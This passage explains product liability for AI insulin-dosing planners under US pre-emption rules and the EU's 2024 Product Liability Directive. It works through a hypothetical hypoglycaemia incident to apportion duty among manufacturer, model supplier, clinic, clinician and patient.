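For insulin systems, the result is rather arbitrary. A patient would find it much harder to sue over the design of the MiniMed 670G, which had a PMA, than over the design of Omnipod 5, which had 510(k) clearance. Omnipod 5's manufacturer could argue that the special controls for insulin controllers are also specific federal requirements, but these controls mostly leave the design open, so the argument would probably fail against most design claims. If the maker of a PMA device released an update outside its change control plan, an injured patient might have a parallel claim.

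### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products. Both make manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless.

The main change for AI is that software is now clearly a product, even when it runs in the cloud or is sold as a service. The directive's introductory text, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, also counts providers of AI systems as software developers, so a supplier whose defective model makes an insulin planner unsafe could be liable alongside the device company. It excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. A developer might argue that a planner's wrong explanation is only information, but the software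 that produced it is still a product.

Several other provisions bear directly on AI devices:

- A manufacturer remains liable for a defect that comes from a software update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, such as logs, if the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.
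- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, was likely.
- A mistake by someone else, such as a clinician, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The patient's own fault can.

Manufacturers can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive doesn't cover the care that hospitals and clinicians provide, so claims against them depend on each country's law.

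### One incident, from the log to each party's duty

Suppose the adult in the insulin example usually doses late for meals. The manufacturer's log contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 June, 02:00 | Language model changes from version A to version B; test of 100 cases passed |
| 2 June, 09:00 | Planner proposes 9 g per unit instead of 10; checker passes it |
| 3 June, 08:12 | Clinician approves after 4 seconds, with 60 proposals in the queue |
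| 3 June, 18:00 | Patient enters the new ratio |
| 9 June, 18:30 | Glucose 110 mg/dL; patient announces 90 g on time; pump gives 10 units |
| 9 June, 21:24 | Controller stops background insulin |
| 9 June, 21:40 | Low-glucose alarm; phone on silent; no response |
| 9 June, 22:00 | Glucose 43 mg/dL |

The patient's partner finds them confused and calls an ambulance. The patient later mentions a bike ride after dinner, which is missing from the log because they didn't use the exercise setting. If the ride made each unit of insulin 10% stronger, then without the controller's help glucose would have settled at:

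- old ratio, no ride: 110 + 450 − 9 × 50 = 110 mg/dL
- new ratio, no ride: 110 + 450 − 10 × 50 = 60 mg/dL
- old ratio with the ride: 110 + 450 − 9 × 55 = 65 mg/dL
- new ratio with the ride: 110 + 450 − 10 × 55 = 10 mg/dL

The severe low required both causes, since either alone would have led to a mild low that the controller could probably have limited. The manufacturer then runs the saved readings through each version ten times. Version A returns a question about when the patient doses and proposes no change, while version B proposes 9 every time.

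| Party | What it did | Duty in question |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Kept using version B after a small test, outside its change control plan | To test changes properly before patients receive them |
| Model supplier | Switched versions without the notice its contract required | To keep its contract and supply a sound component |
| Clinic | Gave the clinician an hour for 60 proposals | To provide enough time for review |
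| Clinician | Approved without asking when the patient doses | To review as a competent colleague would |
| Patient | Left the phone on silent and the exercise setting off | To take reasonable care of themselves |

The manufacturer bears the most responsibility, because it could have kept the planner off until version B had passed a larger test. It could argue that the patient's phone was on silent, but that defence is weak because it could have made the alarm override that setting. If the device was cleared through 510(k), a US lawsuit over its design could probably go ahead. In the EU, the patient could claim full compensation from the manufacturer, less any reduction for the patient's own fault, and the manufacturer could then try to recover some of it from the supplier or the clinic.

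The manufacturer also has to report the injury and protect its other users. The ratios that version B proposed would stay in people's pumps even if the manufacturer went back to version A, so it has to find every patient whose settings came from version B and ask their clinicians to review those settings. It can do this only if it logged the model version with each proposal.

### Can the supervisor be a scapegoat?

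A four-second approval is hard to defend in court. But calling a patient to ask when they dose might take five minutes, so calling 60 patients would take five hours, and the clinic had allowed one hour. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". In a car, the crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human supervisor takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

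Pre-emption can make this worse. If the planner had a PMA, the patient might be unable to sue over its design, which would leave the clinic and the clinician as the main defendants. The manufacturer could also benefit from the same human review twice, first as a reason for the FDA to ask for less evidence and later as a defence when something goes wrong.

The opposing argument is that somebody who knows the patient has to answer for the treatment. The manufacturer has never met the patient and can't ask about late doses. If approving a proposal carried no responsibility, busy clinicians would have even less reason to check it. McGuireWoods expects clinical AI to remain a support tool partly because of state laws on who may practise medicine. The clinician in the example could also have left most of the 60 proposals unapproved and told the clinic that the list was too long. The patients would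 have kept their old ratios in the meantime, at little risk.

The clinician deserves some of the blame, but how much should depend on whether they could realistically have caught the error. Investigators can test this by giving the same proposal to 20 careful colleagues, with the same screen and the same one minute to decide. If 15 of them reject it, the clinician was probably careless. If only two do, most of the fault lies with the screen or the workload, and punishing the clinician would leave the next patient at the same risk.
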